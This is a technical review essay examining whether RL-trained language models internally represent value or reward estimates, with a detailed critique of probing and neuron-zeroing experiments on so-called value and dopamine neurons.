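When a solution in a textbook or online forum contains a sign error, the text that follows is more likely to include a correction, a puzzled reply or an answer that doesn't match the one in the back of the book. A network that represents the error can predict that text better. Later positions draw on the hidden states at earlier ones, so next-token training on a correction also adjusts the states the network computes at the mistake. A base model could therefore learn to track whether a solution is going well without anyone labelling the solution.

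Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, give this kind of look-ahead a mathematical basis. The correct probability for a next token is the total probability of all the complete texts that continue with it, divided by the total for all the texts that share the beginning so far. A perfect next-token predictor therefore takes account of everything that might follow. They prove an exact correspondence between models that score one token at a time and models that score whole texts:

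$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V_q(s \oplus a), \qquad V_q(s) = \log \sum_a \exp q(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is a token's direct contribution to the score of the whole text, and $q$ is the logit. At the last token there is no further value to add. The correspondence holds for functions of unlimited flexibility, so it shows that looking ahead is compatible with next-token prediction, but not that a given network has learned to do it. The score also measures how plausible a text is, so a wrong solution can still score well if it is plausible.

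That second limit matters even more for the claim that base models contain a ready-made reward. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, assume that the training text came from an expert whose choices were soft-optimal for some unknown reward. Inferring a reward from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning, and they prove that next-token training solves one version of it. From the logits $\hat f$ they extract an "endogenous" reward for each token:

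$$\hat r(s,a) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(a \mid s) + \hat V(s) - \hat V(s \oplus a), \qquad \hat V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp(\hat f(s,a)/\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a temperature. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving $\alpha$ times the log-probability of the response plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The more probable of two answers to the same question therefore always gets the higher reward. If the "expert" is everyone who has written on the web, a common mistake can get a higher reward than a rare correct solution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could recover the true reward even if they knew the expert's behaviour completely, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Their guarantee covers only comparisons between responses.

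Their experiments fit this reading. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.2% on average, just above the best of four trained reward models. On the mathematics questions it scored 56.7%, where guessing would give about 50%. Asking the same model whether each answer was correct gave a slightly higher score, 58.5%.

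Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the endogenous reward, which raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. The same base model gained about 22 points in SimpleRL-Zoo, which rewarded correct answers. The benchmarks and settings differ, but the larger gain suggests that checking answers provides a good deal of information that likelihood does not.

The value term in the formula has even weaker support. Adding a constant to all the logits at one position changes neither the predictions nor the next-token loss, so one can shift the logits until $\hat V$ is zero everywhere. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recast a fuller form of the inverse method as next-token training plus a penalty on temporal differences. This penalty ties the value at one token to the value at the next,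 and ordinary training lacks it. Researchers who want absolute action values usually train for them. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), Q-learning fits the logits to action values directly, and *Q-SFT* (2024) describes the common practice of adding new value outputs to the network.

*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) measured essentially this value term, with its sign reversed, in a frozen model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The term's average over the reasoning tokens had no detectable correlation with how much the rewards varied within a group of attempts, while its average over the tokens that stated moves had a correlation of 0.54. The test is indirect because it uses the spread of the rewards, not their average.

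An inherited estimate is still possible, since it might sit in the hidden states and never appear as a level in the logits. Whether a model inherits one depends on what its training text contains. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) objects that web text often gives a problem and its answer but omits the steps between them. A model trained on such text would see few half-finished solutions and learn little about how they end. This objection is weaker for Qwen2.5 if Zeng and colleagues are right that its training data included a lot of model-written text.

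### How a policy could do without value

The sceptical case begins with the way policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, change the weights. In the simplest version, the average update is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[(r - b) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $b$ is a baseline, often an estimate of value. Provided $b$ doesn't depend on the token chosen, its average contribution at each step is

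$$b \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

So the baseline affects only how much the update varies from one sample to the next. For example, if a model makes a single choice, controlled by one logit, and is right half the time, the slope of the log-probability is +0.5 for the right choice and −0.5 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, the update is 0.5 after a success and 0 after a failure, which averages 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, it is 0.25 every time.

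GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline. In a group of eight, subtracting this average has the same effect as subtracting the average of the other seven responses and shrinking the result by an eighth. Dividing by the standard deviation mainly changes how much each problem counts. The group average is GRPO's only estimate of value, and the training program computes it for convenience. With enough samples, the network could learn without it, because training would still make tokens more likely if they tend to come before correct answers. For example, substituting a solution back into the equation is useful however likely the solution is to be right, so training can strengthen this habit without teaching the network to estimate that likelihood.

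This removes one reason to expect a value signal, but it doesn't rule one out, because a quantity that doesn't appear in the update rule may still help the policy earn reward, as the checking example shows.

Sceptics explain why probes predict success by arguing that a network working on a problem must represent what sort of problem it is, and some sorts are harder than others. Before the model has written anything, the value of its position is the same thing as the problem's difficulty for that model, so no probe at that point can distinguish a representation of value from one of difficulty. Value and difficulty differ later, when one attempt at a problem is going well and another at the same problem is going badly.

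Choi and colleagues found useful information in the model's hidden states over the prompt and the reasoning, and in the average uncertainty of its token choices. They suggest that together these capture the difficulty of the prompt and the uncertainty of the policy. Training with a baseline built from them gave better mathematics results than PPO with a separate critic, so a correlate of success can evidently replace a value estimate in training.

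How hard a problem is in general can differ from how hard it is for a particular model. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that a strong general-purpose model, without special training, failed to predict accurately how well a specific policy would do, so knowing a lot of mathematics is apparently not enough. But that model was an outside judge, and a policy's own hidden states may contain information about its weaknesses that an outside judge lacks.

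A model can also learn to judge solutions without being able to produce them. Razin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Its rewards ranked valid routes above invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, yet it couldn't generate a single valid route. The experiment doesn't show the reverse case, a model that solves problems without judging its progress, which is what the sceptical view requires.

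### Value information in the backward pass

The equations for the baseline leave out how the gradient travels through the network. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that this gradient carries information about value even when training uses no critic.

Their argument starts from an idealised model in which every state is a continuous vector, each state depends smoothly on the one before, and all randomness comes from noise added to the actions. One can then calculate how much the rest of the reward, $R_t$, would change if the state at step $t$ shifted slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust the weights, computes this sensitivity from the last step back to the first. Averaged over the possible continuations, it equals the slope of the value function:

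$$\lambda_t = \frac{\partial R_t}{\partial s_t}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\lambda_t \mid s_t = s] = \frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial s}$$

In real language models, sampling a token breaks the smooth path, because a tiny change in the probabilities either changes the token completely or leaves it as it was. Gradients can still flow back through attention, the mechanism by which later positions read earlier hidden states. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the missing part at each step by a constant times $\sqrt{H_t / \log |\mathcal{V}|}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the square root is 0.09 at an entropy of 0.1 and 0.29 at an entropy of 1. The approximation is therefore worst where several continuations are likely, such as when the model chooses between two approaches to a problem.

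They used 20 checkpoints from the original training of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, and a task of copying a label from A to D. The reward was the probability of the correct label, which let them compute exact gradients. A score based on the theory had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement from 10 to 30 steps of GRPO. They describe the setup as partly toy-like, and the task involves no reasoning during which value could rise or fall.

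Even if the hypothesis holds for long solutions, a value gradient is a different thing from a value estimate in the hidden state. The training program computes the gradient after the response is complete and scored. While the model is writing, there is no gradient to consult. The gradient also gives a slope and not a level, so adding 0.6 to the value of every state would leave it unchanged. In GRPO, where every token of a response shares one advantage $\hat A$, the signal that reaches the hidden state $h_t$ is

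$$\hat\lambda_t = \hat A \, \frac{\partial}{\partial h_t} \sum_{k \ge t} \log \pi(o_k \mid s_k)$$

with $o_k$ the token written at step $k$. For a correct response, this is the direction that would have made the rest of the response more likely, and for a wrong one it is the opposite. Many thousands of such updates might leave an estimate of value in the weights, where later forward passes could use it. The hypothesis makes that easier to imagine, but nothing in the proof requires it.

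Another part of the theory fits the view that reinforcement learning selects among responses the model can already give. Asadulaev and colleagues predict the largest gains when a model already produces some good responses that training can make more common.

### Where the views part

None of these arguments settles what a particular trained network contains. They do lead to different expectations on six questions that experiments can address.

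| Question | If a capable policy comes to carry value | If text prediction supplies the estimate | If a policy needs no estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a few neurons carry an estimate of success? | Probably, since Xu and colleagues argue that such useful information should get compact storage | Possibly, and the base model should have them too | A few neurons may predict success by encoding something else |
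| Does the network register prediction errors as it reasons? | Yes, at steps that change its chance of success | Yes, where similar text would foreshadow success or failure | Only as a by-product, for instance of words that mark a correction |
| Do probes read the state of the reasoning or the difficulty of the question? | The state of the reasoning, for this model in particular | The state of the reasoning, as far as the text reveals it | Mostly the difficulty of the question |
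| Does the model act on its own estimate? | Yes, when it stops, checks or backtracks | Perhaps only after reinforcement learning connects the estimate to behaviour | No, because learned habits are enough |
| Does reinforcement learning create the signal or inherit it? | The signal should grow as training improves the policy | It inherits the signal and may strengthen it | It changes which problems the model solves, and the correlates change with them |
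| Does the signal stand for reward? | It should follow whatever the training rewarded | It should follow what text associates with success | No, even if it happens to correlate with reward |

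## Whether a few neurons carry an estimate of success

In a paper first posted in February 2026 and since revised, Xu and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the coordinates in a hidden state, called value neurons, are enough to predict whether a model will solve a problem. They also report that zeroing these neurons at a single early layer can cut a model's accuracy in math by more than half. The second result is much harder to interpret than the first.

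### Training a probe and cutting it down

The experiment starts with a set of problems and a sampled solution to each, scored 1 or 0. Xu and colleagues pick one layer and train a probe on its hidden states at every token of these solutions. The probe is a small network with 1,024 intermediate units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the whole hidden state, and a final unit combines their outputs into one number, the predicted reward. Hidden states in Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo have 3,584 coordinates, so a probe for this model has about 3.7 million weights.

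The obvious way to train such a probe is to have it predict the final reward directly. Xu and colleagues use the prediction error instead. For a response of $T$ tokens, training minimises the average of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})\right]^2 + \left[r - V(s_T)\right]^2$$

with $\gamma$ set to 0.99999. The last term ties the estimate at the end of the response to the actual score, and the other terms tie each estimate to the next one. Their reason for this choice is that a probe trained directly on the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question, while this loss requires consistency from step to step.

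But the loss doesn't guarantee that the probe tracks the reasoning. A flexible probe that had memorised its training solutions could minimise the sum by moving from the starting estimate to the reward in equal steps. A correct 1,000-token solution that started at 0.5 would then get about 0.75 at its midpoint, even if the model had just made a sign error. Many implementations of this kind of learning avoid the problem by holding the later estimate fixed while they adjust the earlier one.

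In the main test, the probe scores each test problem after the model has read it and before the model writes the first token of its answer. Scores computed this early can differ between problems but not between attempts at the same problem. Xu and colleagues grade them by AUC.

Xu and colleagues then remove inputs from the trained probe. They rank each coordinate $j$ by the total size of the weights that connect it to the intermediate units,

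$$I_j = \sum_{k=1}^{1024} |W_{kj}|$$

and drop the lowest-ranked coordinates, up to 99% of them. The coordinates that survive are the value neurons at that level of pruning. One percent is about 36 coordinates in the 7-billion-parameter model and 51 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

Pruning did not significantly reduce the AUC in layers 2 to 4 of Qwen-2.5-14B-SimpleRL-Zoo on GSM8K or on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct and Qwen3.5-0.8B, and on tests of science questions, coding and instruction-following. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct did not come from zero RL training, so the pattern is not specific to models trained that way. The tests did not include models above 32 billion parameters.

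Xu and colleagues describe the AUC before the answer as moderate. It was mostly above 0.8 at the last token of the finished response in a test on four models, including the 7- and 14-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo models. One would expect an estimate of success to improve by then, because the hidden state can draw on the whole solution. But the test at the end used a different set of problems, Minerva Math, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A finished response also offers easier clues, such as whether it states an answer at all.

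### Why one number need not mean a few neurons

The argument for expecting so few neurons has two steps. Xu and colleagues first point out that everything in a hidden state $h$ that helps to predict a 0-or-1 reward can be summed up in one number. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds of success given } h = L(h) \times \text{odds of success overall}$$

where $L(h)$ is how many times as common $h$ is before successes as before failures. If a model solves half of all problems, its overall odds are 1 to 1. A hidden state that is four times as common before successes then gives odds of 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8. No other detail of the hidden state matters for this prediction.

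Xu and colleagues next argue from the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has coordinates by having features share them, but features that are frequent and important in training get their own. An estimate of success is useful throughout a solution, so it should have its own coordinates. They offer this argument, too, only as motivation.

The step from Bayes' rule shows that one number is enough, but not where the network keeps it. Let $d$ be the number of coordinates and $n$ everything else in the hidden state. The network could store the value $V$ in either of these ways:

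$$h = V\,(1, 0, \dots, 0) + n \qquad \text{or} \qquad h = \frac{V}{\sqrt{d}}\,(1, 1, \dots, 1) + n$$

$V$ sits in a single coordinate in one case and is spread across every coordinate in the other. Both signals are one-dimensional, and later layers can read either just as easily, because a layer first takes weighted sums of its input.

A network can be converted from one layout to the other without changing its behaviour. Rotating every hidden state leaves the outputs unchanged if the scaling factors in the network's normalisation steps are first absorbed into the weights that read from and write to the hidden state, and those weights are then adjusted to cancel the rotation. So the usefulness of an estimate is no reason to expect it in a few coordinates. It would end up there only if training tended to favour individual coordinates, and that tendency would favour value only if value mattered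 a great deal to the policy, which sceptics deny.

The pruning experiment helps distinguish between the two layouts, but less than it seems to. Suppose the signal is spread evenly and each coordinate adds its own independent noise. Keeping $k$ of the $d$ coordinates then multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is one tenth when 1% remain. An AUC of 0.80 for the full readout would fall to about 0.53, so a curve that stays level rules this case out.

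Suppose instead that the coordinates share their noise, perhaps because they all reflect the same rough guess about how hard the problem is. Any 1% of them would then predict success as well as the whole hidden state. Real hidden states lie somewhere between these extremes. To find out where, one could train a fresh probe on a random 1% of the coordinates and see how much worse it does. The main pruning results don't include this comparison, so they show that a few coordinates are sufficient to predict success, but not that the rest lack the information.

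The ranking also has a weakness, because $I_j$ depends partly on the scale of each coordinate. A coordinate with small activations needs larger weights to affect the probe as much as one with large activations. An earlier version of the paper also treats an improvement in prediction after some pruning as further evidence for the neurons, but removing inputs could improve predictions just by reducing overfitting. With the 80:20 split listed in that version's settings, MATH500 supplies only 400 training problems for a probe with millions of weights.

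### Value neurons against question length

Xu and colleagues compared value neurons with four other ways of predicting success before the answer begins: a linear probe on the full hidden state, the probability of the most likely first token, the length of the question, and the model's rating of its own confidence from 0 to 1 without solving the problem. The table gives the AUC of each method.

| Model and benchmark | Value neurons | Question length | Linear probe | Stated confidence | First-token probability |
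|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3-4B, MATH500 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, MATH500 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ARC | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-4B, ARC | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
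| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Value neurons have the highest average AUC, but question length comes second, ahead of the linear probe. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length predicts success better than the value neurons do, with an AUC of 0.77 against 0.71 on MATH500 and 0.65 against 0.63 on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On Gemma-3-4B, the two are nearly equal on MATH500. A measure that involves no understanding of these problems can therefore reach an AUC of about 0.7.

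The comparison also favours value neurons slightly, because Xu and colleagues report their AUC at the best level of pruning and make no such choice for the other methods. If they chose that level on the test problems, the figures for value neurons are somewhat too high. With 70 successes and 30 failures, an AUC near 0.7 also has a standard error of about 0.05, so no single row is decisive, whether question length leads, as on Qwen3.5-0.8B, or value neurons lead, as in the other rows.

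The advantage over length on ARC (0.63 to 0.56 on average) and a transfer test are better evidence that the neurons carry information beyond length. In the transfer test, a probe trained on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an AUC of 0.692 on GSM8K, against 0.661 for length. A more direct test would check whether value neurons still predict success among questions of the same length.

The table includes no SimpleRL-Zoo models, but Xu and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo in an earlier version of the paper, using a better target. They had the model attempt each MATH500 problem 32 times and compared the predictions with the fraction it got right, which is a direct estimate of the value at the start. The rank correlation was 0.47 for value neurons and 0.46 for the linear probe on the full hidden state, but only 0.08 for the model's stated confidence and 0.09 for its first-token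 probability. For this model, then, the hidden state contains information about success that the stated confidence doesn't reflect, but a linear probe on all the coordinates recovers it about as well as a few neurons do. The comparison did not include question length.

### What happens when the neurons are set to zero

Xu and colleagues tested whether Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo needs its value neurons by setting the top 1% of them to zero in one layer and running the model on MATH500. The intact model answered 75.2% of the problems correctly.

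They repeated this with four other selections of the same size, one of them random. "Next-token neurons" came from a probe with the same design, trained to predict the next token instead of the reward. "Large weights" were the coordinates with the largest weights in the output matrix of the layer's feed-forward part. The fourth selection used Wanda, a pruning method based on the size of a weight and the typical size of the activation it multiplies. The table gives accuracy in percent after each intervention.

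| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token neurons | Large weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

With 500 problems, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the small changes in the random and next-token columns could be chance. The losses from zeroing value neurons are too large to be chance, and at layer 5 the model solved only 6 of the 500 problems. These neurons clearly matter to the computation, but it is unclear whether that is because they carry an estimate of success.

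The next-token column shows why this doubt is reasonable. The model's only task is to choose the next token, yet it performed no worse when Xu and colleagues zeroed the coordinates that a probe relied on most to predict that token. So a probe can rely heavily on a coordinate that the model doesn't need, perhaps because the network holds the same information elsewhere. The probe's reliance on value neurons therefore cannot by itself explain why removing them does so much harm.

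Another comparison, from the earlier version, casts doubt on the explanation. Xu and colleagues trained a second probe on the final reward alone, without the terms that tie each estimate to the next, and zeroed the top 1% of coordinates it identified. Accuracy after zeroing at layers 2, 3, 4 and 5 was 74.8%, 69.0%, 53.6% and 68.2%. Accuracy fell by an average of 8.8 points, compared with 54.9 for the original value neurons. They conclude that training on prediction errors finds neurons more critical to reasoning.

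However, both probes learned to predict the same reward from the same hidden states. At layer 2, zeroing the coordinates selected by one probe halved the model's accuracy, while zeroing those selected by the other had no effect. The damage may therefore depend on something other than reward information that the prediction-error loss favours. This loss penalises changes from one token to the next, so a coordinate with a large, steady activation might help the probe keep its output steady. Zeroing such a coordinate could disrupt later layers even if it is unrelated to success.

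Researchers have described several kinds of unusually fragile structure in language models, and the current version of the paper compares value neurons with four of them:

- **Massive activations** are a handful of activations that can be thousands of times larger than is typical.
- **Super weights** are single weights whose removal can ruin a model's output.
- **Rogue dimensions** are coordinates with such extreme values that they dominate measures of similarity between hidden states.
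- **Attention sinks** are tokens, often the first in the text, that receive a large share of the model's attention while contributing little meaning.

These comparisons cover only layer 2, but the worst losses were at layers 3 and 5. At layer 3, the Wanda selection led to a loss of 27 points and the selection by large weights led to a loss of 13.6, although neither rule uses information about reward. Xu and colleagues still list overlap between value neurons and coordinates with large activations as a possible confound.

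The losses also seem too severe for a model that lost only its estimate of success. Such a model might check its work at the wrong moments or persist with a bad approach, but it should still solve the easiest problems in MATH500, which take a few lines of routine algebra. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the intervention disrupted the model's general ability to write a usable solution.

### Long solutions and short answers

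Xu and colleagues tried to rule out general damage by zeroing the same layer-2 neurons and giving the model two more reasoning tests, along with PopQA and EntityQuestions, which ask for facts.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2 | 37.0 | −38.2 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0 | 52.8 | −40.2 |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2 | 66.2 | −16.0 |
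| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6 | 46.2 | +3.6 |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2 | 24.2 | −3.0 |

They take the contrast to suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward. But the reasoning tasks also need much longer answers than the factual ones. An intervention that slightly damaged every token the model wrote would ruin long solutions and leave short answers almost untouched.

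A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows how well this would fit. Suppose the intervention adds a small probability $\epsilon$ of a fatal slip at each token. A response of $n$ tokens that would have been correct then stays correct with probability

$$(1 - \epsilon)^n \approx e^{-\epsilon n}$$

If MATH500 solutions average 500 tokens, the fall from 75.2% to 37.0% requires an $\epsilon$ of 0.0014, or one error that ruins the solution every 700 tokens. The same rate would produce the observed losses on GSM8K and ARC if solutions averaged 400 tokens and about 150 tokens, respectively. On PopQA, a five-token answer would almost always be free of such errors, and accuracy would drop by only 0.3 points. A single error rate per token could thus explain all the results in the table, with no role for reward.

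Even the collapse at layer 5 could go unnoticed on factual questions. A fall from 75.2% to 1.2% over 500 tokens implies an error that ruins the answer every 120 tokens, which would lower accuracy on five-token PopQA answers by less than 2 points. This calculation is crude, because real errors are not independent and a model sometimes corrects them, but it shows that the factual tests were unlikely to detect general damage.

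Better tests would vary answer length separately from the need to reason. Copying a long passage requires many tokens but hardly any judgement about success, while a multiple-choice question may require reasoning but only a one-token answer. Zeroing the value neurons should leave copying intact if they carry an estimate that the model uses in reasoning, but should impair it if zeroing them damages every token.

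Kong et al. (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, used a control that would help here. They intervened on a small group of neurons that they link to grammar, and compared the effects with those of a control intervention matched on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The intervention on the chosen neurons did more harm to grammar than the control did, but less harm on unrelated tests. General damage can't explain this pattern, because a more damaging intervention should do worse on both. Kong et al. also found that small losses at individual layers accumulate through the depth of the network, so a modest disturbance in an early layer may grow.

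*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a broader design. For each of many tasks, the researchers found the most important 0.1% of neurons and measured how much interfering with them impaired each of the other tasks. Interfering with neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The main experiments replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a different input, because later layers are more likely to receive such a value in normal operation than zero. Replacement with zero gave similar results in that study, so zeroing is not necessarily a flaw in the value-neuron experiment. The more important difference is that the study tested each task's neurons on all the other tasks. The equivalent here would be to also find the neurons most important for factual recall and check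 that zeroing them does not impair mathematics.

Xu and colleagues compared zeroing value neurons with zeroing the same number of random ones, but this doesn't ensure that both disturb the model equally. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), removing parts of the feed-forward layers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model changed its hidden states about ten times as much, at the peak, as removing parts of the attention mechanism. In a small Gemma model, the ratio was about two. If value neurons have large activations, zeroing 36 of them changes the hidden state much more than zeroing 36 random ones, and the random control disturbs the model too little to be a fair comparison.

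### Stability across datasets and models

Xu and colleagues also argue that value neurons are an intrinsic feature of a model because they turn up in the same places on different tasks. They trained separate probes on GSM8K, MATH500 and ARC at layer 3 of Qwen-2.5-14B-SimpleRL-Zoo. For each pair of probes, they divided the number of value neurons that both had selected by the number that at least one had selected. For random selections this ratio is about

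$$\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

where $p$ is the fraction pruned, so it is only 0.005 when 1% of coordinates remain. The observed overlap was consistently higher than the random level and rose sharply as pruning approached 100%. Value neurons in Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo also overlapped with those in another model trained by reinforcement learning from the same base, and with those in the base model itself.

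This makes it unlikely that the probes' selection of coordinates is arbitrary, but it doesn't show what the coordinates do. Coordinates with unusually large activations also tend to be the same across tasks, and two models trained from the same base would be likely to inherit them. Overlap between datasets also doesn't show how much the selection would change if the probe were trained on new responses to the same problems. Xu and colleagues name this as another unresolved confound.

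A related experiment shows that stable features can fail a causal test. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* compares Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics with GRPO. The researchers used a crosscoder, which learns a common set of features from the activations of two models, to find features that belonged mainly to one of them. These features reappeared when the researchers retrained the crosscoder from different random starting points. But in 100 paired tests, removing them did not affect the task more specifically than removing random features of matched magnitude.

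The researchers also ran the crosscoder on activations from the base model alone, split into two halves. It found 50 to 200 times as many "specific" features as in the comparison between the two models, and they were about equally stable. The method therefore detected systematic differences between any two sets of activations, whether or not they were related to training. Crosscoder features are not single coordinates, so the result doesn't apply directly to value neurons. But it shows why the zeroing experiments need a control matched for magnitude, which would address the most serious remaining doubt about them.

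### How the claims have changed

Revisions have made some of the paper's causal claims more cautious. An earlier version mentions two limitations, the need for tasks with a clear reward and the lack of tests on models above 32 billion parameters. The current version adds that the interventions offer only preliminary insights, and its section on them now says that value neurons "might be" necessary for reasoning and "might be" specifically related to reward. But the abstract still claims "causal evidence", and the conclusion still says that the interventions "confirm" a specific tie to reward signals.

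The evidence on prediction has since grown. Xu and colleagues replaced the comparison on one SimpleRL-Zoo model, in which value neurons only matched a full linear probe, with a comparison across four other models, in which the value neurons outperformed the probe. They also added the transfer test on GSM8K and the comparison with the base model. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, meaning that its plan was recorded before the results were known.

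## Whether the network registers prediction errors as it reasons

A running estimate of value indicates how well a solution is going, but telling whether the last step helped or hurt requires comparing it with an earlier estimate. Xu and colleagues report that a second small group of coordinates, which they call "dopamine neurons", tracks the difference between the two estimates. They have reasonable evidence that these coordinates carry some information about rising and falling chances of success, but much weaker evidence that the network computes a prediction error.

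### Measuring the change from one paragraph to the next

To look for prediction errors inside the network, researchers first need to know the true errors. In the current version of their paper, Xu and colleagues split each response into paragraphs and estimate the value at each boundary by having the model finish the solution from there several times. A paragraph's prediction error is the change in value from its start to its end.

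They then run the model over the whole response and record every coordinate at every token. They normalise each coordinate $n$ by its mean and standard deviation over that response,

$$\tilde h_{j,n} = \frac{h_{j,n} - \bar h_n}{\sigma_n}$$

where $j$ is the token, and average the result over each paragraph. A probe learns to predict the prediction error from these averages. The averaging imitates neuroscience, where researchers measure dopamine responses as firing rates over a window of time.

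Normalising in this way is a useful control because it removes any feature that stays constant through a response, such as a fixed marker of an easy question. But it also removes part of a real prediction error signal. Suppose one response has three equally long paragraphs that take the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, and another has three that take it from 0.8 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The errors are 0, +0.3 and 0 in the first response, and −0.3, 0 and −0.3 in the second. A coordinate that carried these errors exactly would have identical normalised activations in both, because the middle error is 0.3 higher than the other two in each response, so the method underrates such a coordinate. The mean and standard deviation also depend on later text in the response, so the probe's input includes some information that was not available to the network at the time.

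### A weak correlation

The probe's predictions have a modest rank correlation with the sampled errors. Xu and colleagues keep only the paragraphs where the value changed by more than a set threshold. For Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo on MATH500, they report these averages over all layers and three random seeds:

| Changes kept | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Larger than 0.1 | 0.152 |
| Larger than 0.2 | 0.267 |
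| Larger than 0.3 | 0.281 |
| Larger than 0.4 | 0.193 |

They use the threshold of 0.3, which gives the highest of the four figures. If rises and drops were equally common and the probe could only tell them apart, a correlation of 0.281 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.69, which is clearly better than chance but far from reliable. Because this is an average across layers, some layers must do better.

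It makes sense to discard small changes because many of them are sampling noise. If each value came from 16 completions, for example, two estimates of an unchanged value of 0.5 would differ by more than 0.1 about 60% of the time, but by more than 0.3 only about 11% of the time. The low correlation at 0.1 may therefore be due more to noisy measurements than to the network itself. The correlation may decline at 0.4 because few paragraphs change the value that much.

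However, the filter also means that a probe could predict the direction of many large changes from a leftover trace of earlier confidence, without detecting any change. Value can't exceed 1, so a paragraph that starts at 0.8 can raise it by at most 0.2. Suppose that from 0.8 the value rises to 0.9 six times out of seven and falls to 0.2 the seventh time. These errors average zero, as they must when the values are exact, but the filter discards all the rises and keeps the fall. Among the paragraphs that remain, the value always falls if it started above 0.7 and always rises if it started below 0.3.

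### Neuron 1517

The most striking example is coordinate 1517 in layer 5 of Qwen-2.5-14B-SimpleRL-Zoo. On one MATH500 problem, where the estimated value was low at the start but the model succeeded, the neuron's activation spiked around the 300th token, as the model derived a key conclusion. It fell back while the next steps followed predictably, then peaked again when the model computed the answer. On another problem, the estimated value was high at the start but the model failed. The model reasoned correctly for about 400 tokens, and the activation dropped when it made a mistake within the next 200. The activation showed a similar peak and trough in a pair of responses to Minerva Math problems.

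The first version of the paper selected such neurons in a different way, without sampling values partway through the solution. Xu and colleagues collected unexpected successes, where the value probe had given a low score before the answer began, and unexpected failures, where it had given a high one. They smoothed each coordinate's normalised activation and scored the coordinate by

$$D_i = \text{median peak in unexpected successes} - \text{median trough in unexpected failures}$$

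The 50 highest-scoring coordinates in each layer became its dopamine neurons.

This score ignores troughs in successes and peaks in failures. A coordinate that swung between +2 and −2 in every response, whatever the outcome, would score 4. The method also required the median peak to be positive and the median trough negative, but almost any coordinate meets this requirement after normalisation, because its average over each response is zero. The method therefore favours coordinates with large, slow swings. A coordinate that only distinguished equations from prose might score well, and would probably do so on any set of mathematics problems. Neuron 1517's appearance in the top 50 on both Minerva Math and MATH500 is therefore not very informative. A simple check would be to swap the successes and failures and see whether the score falls.

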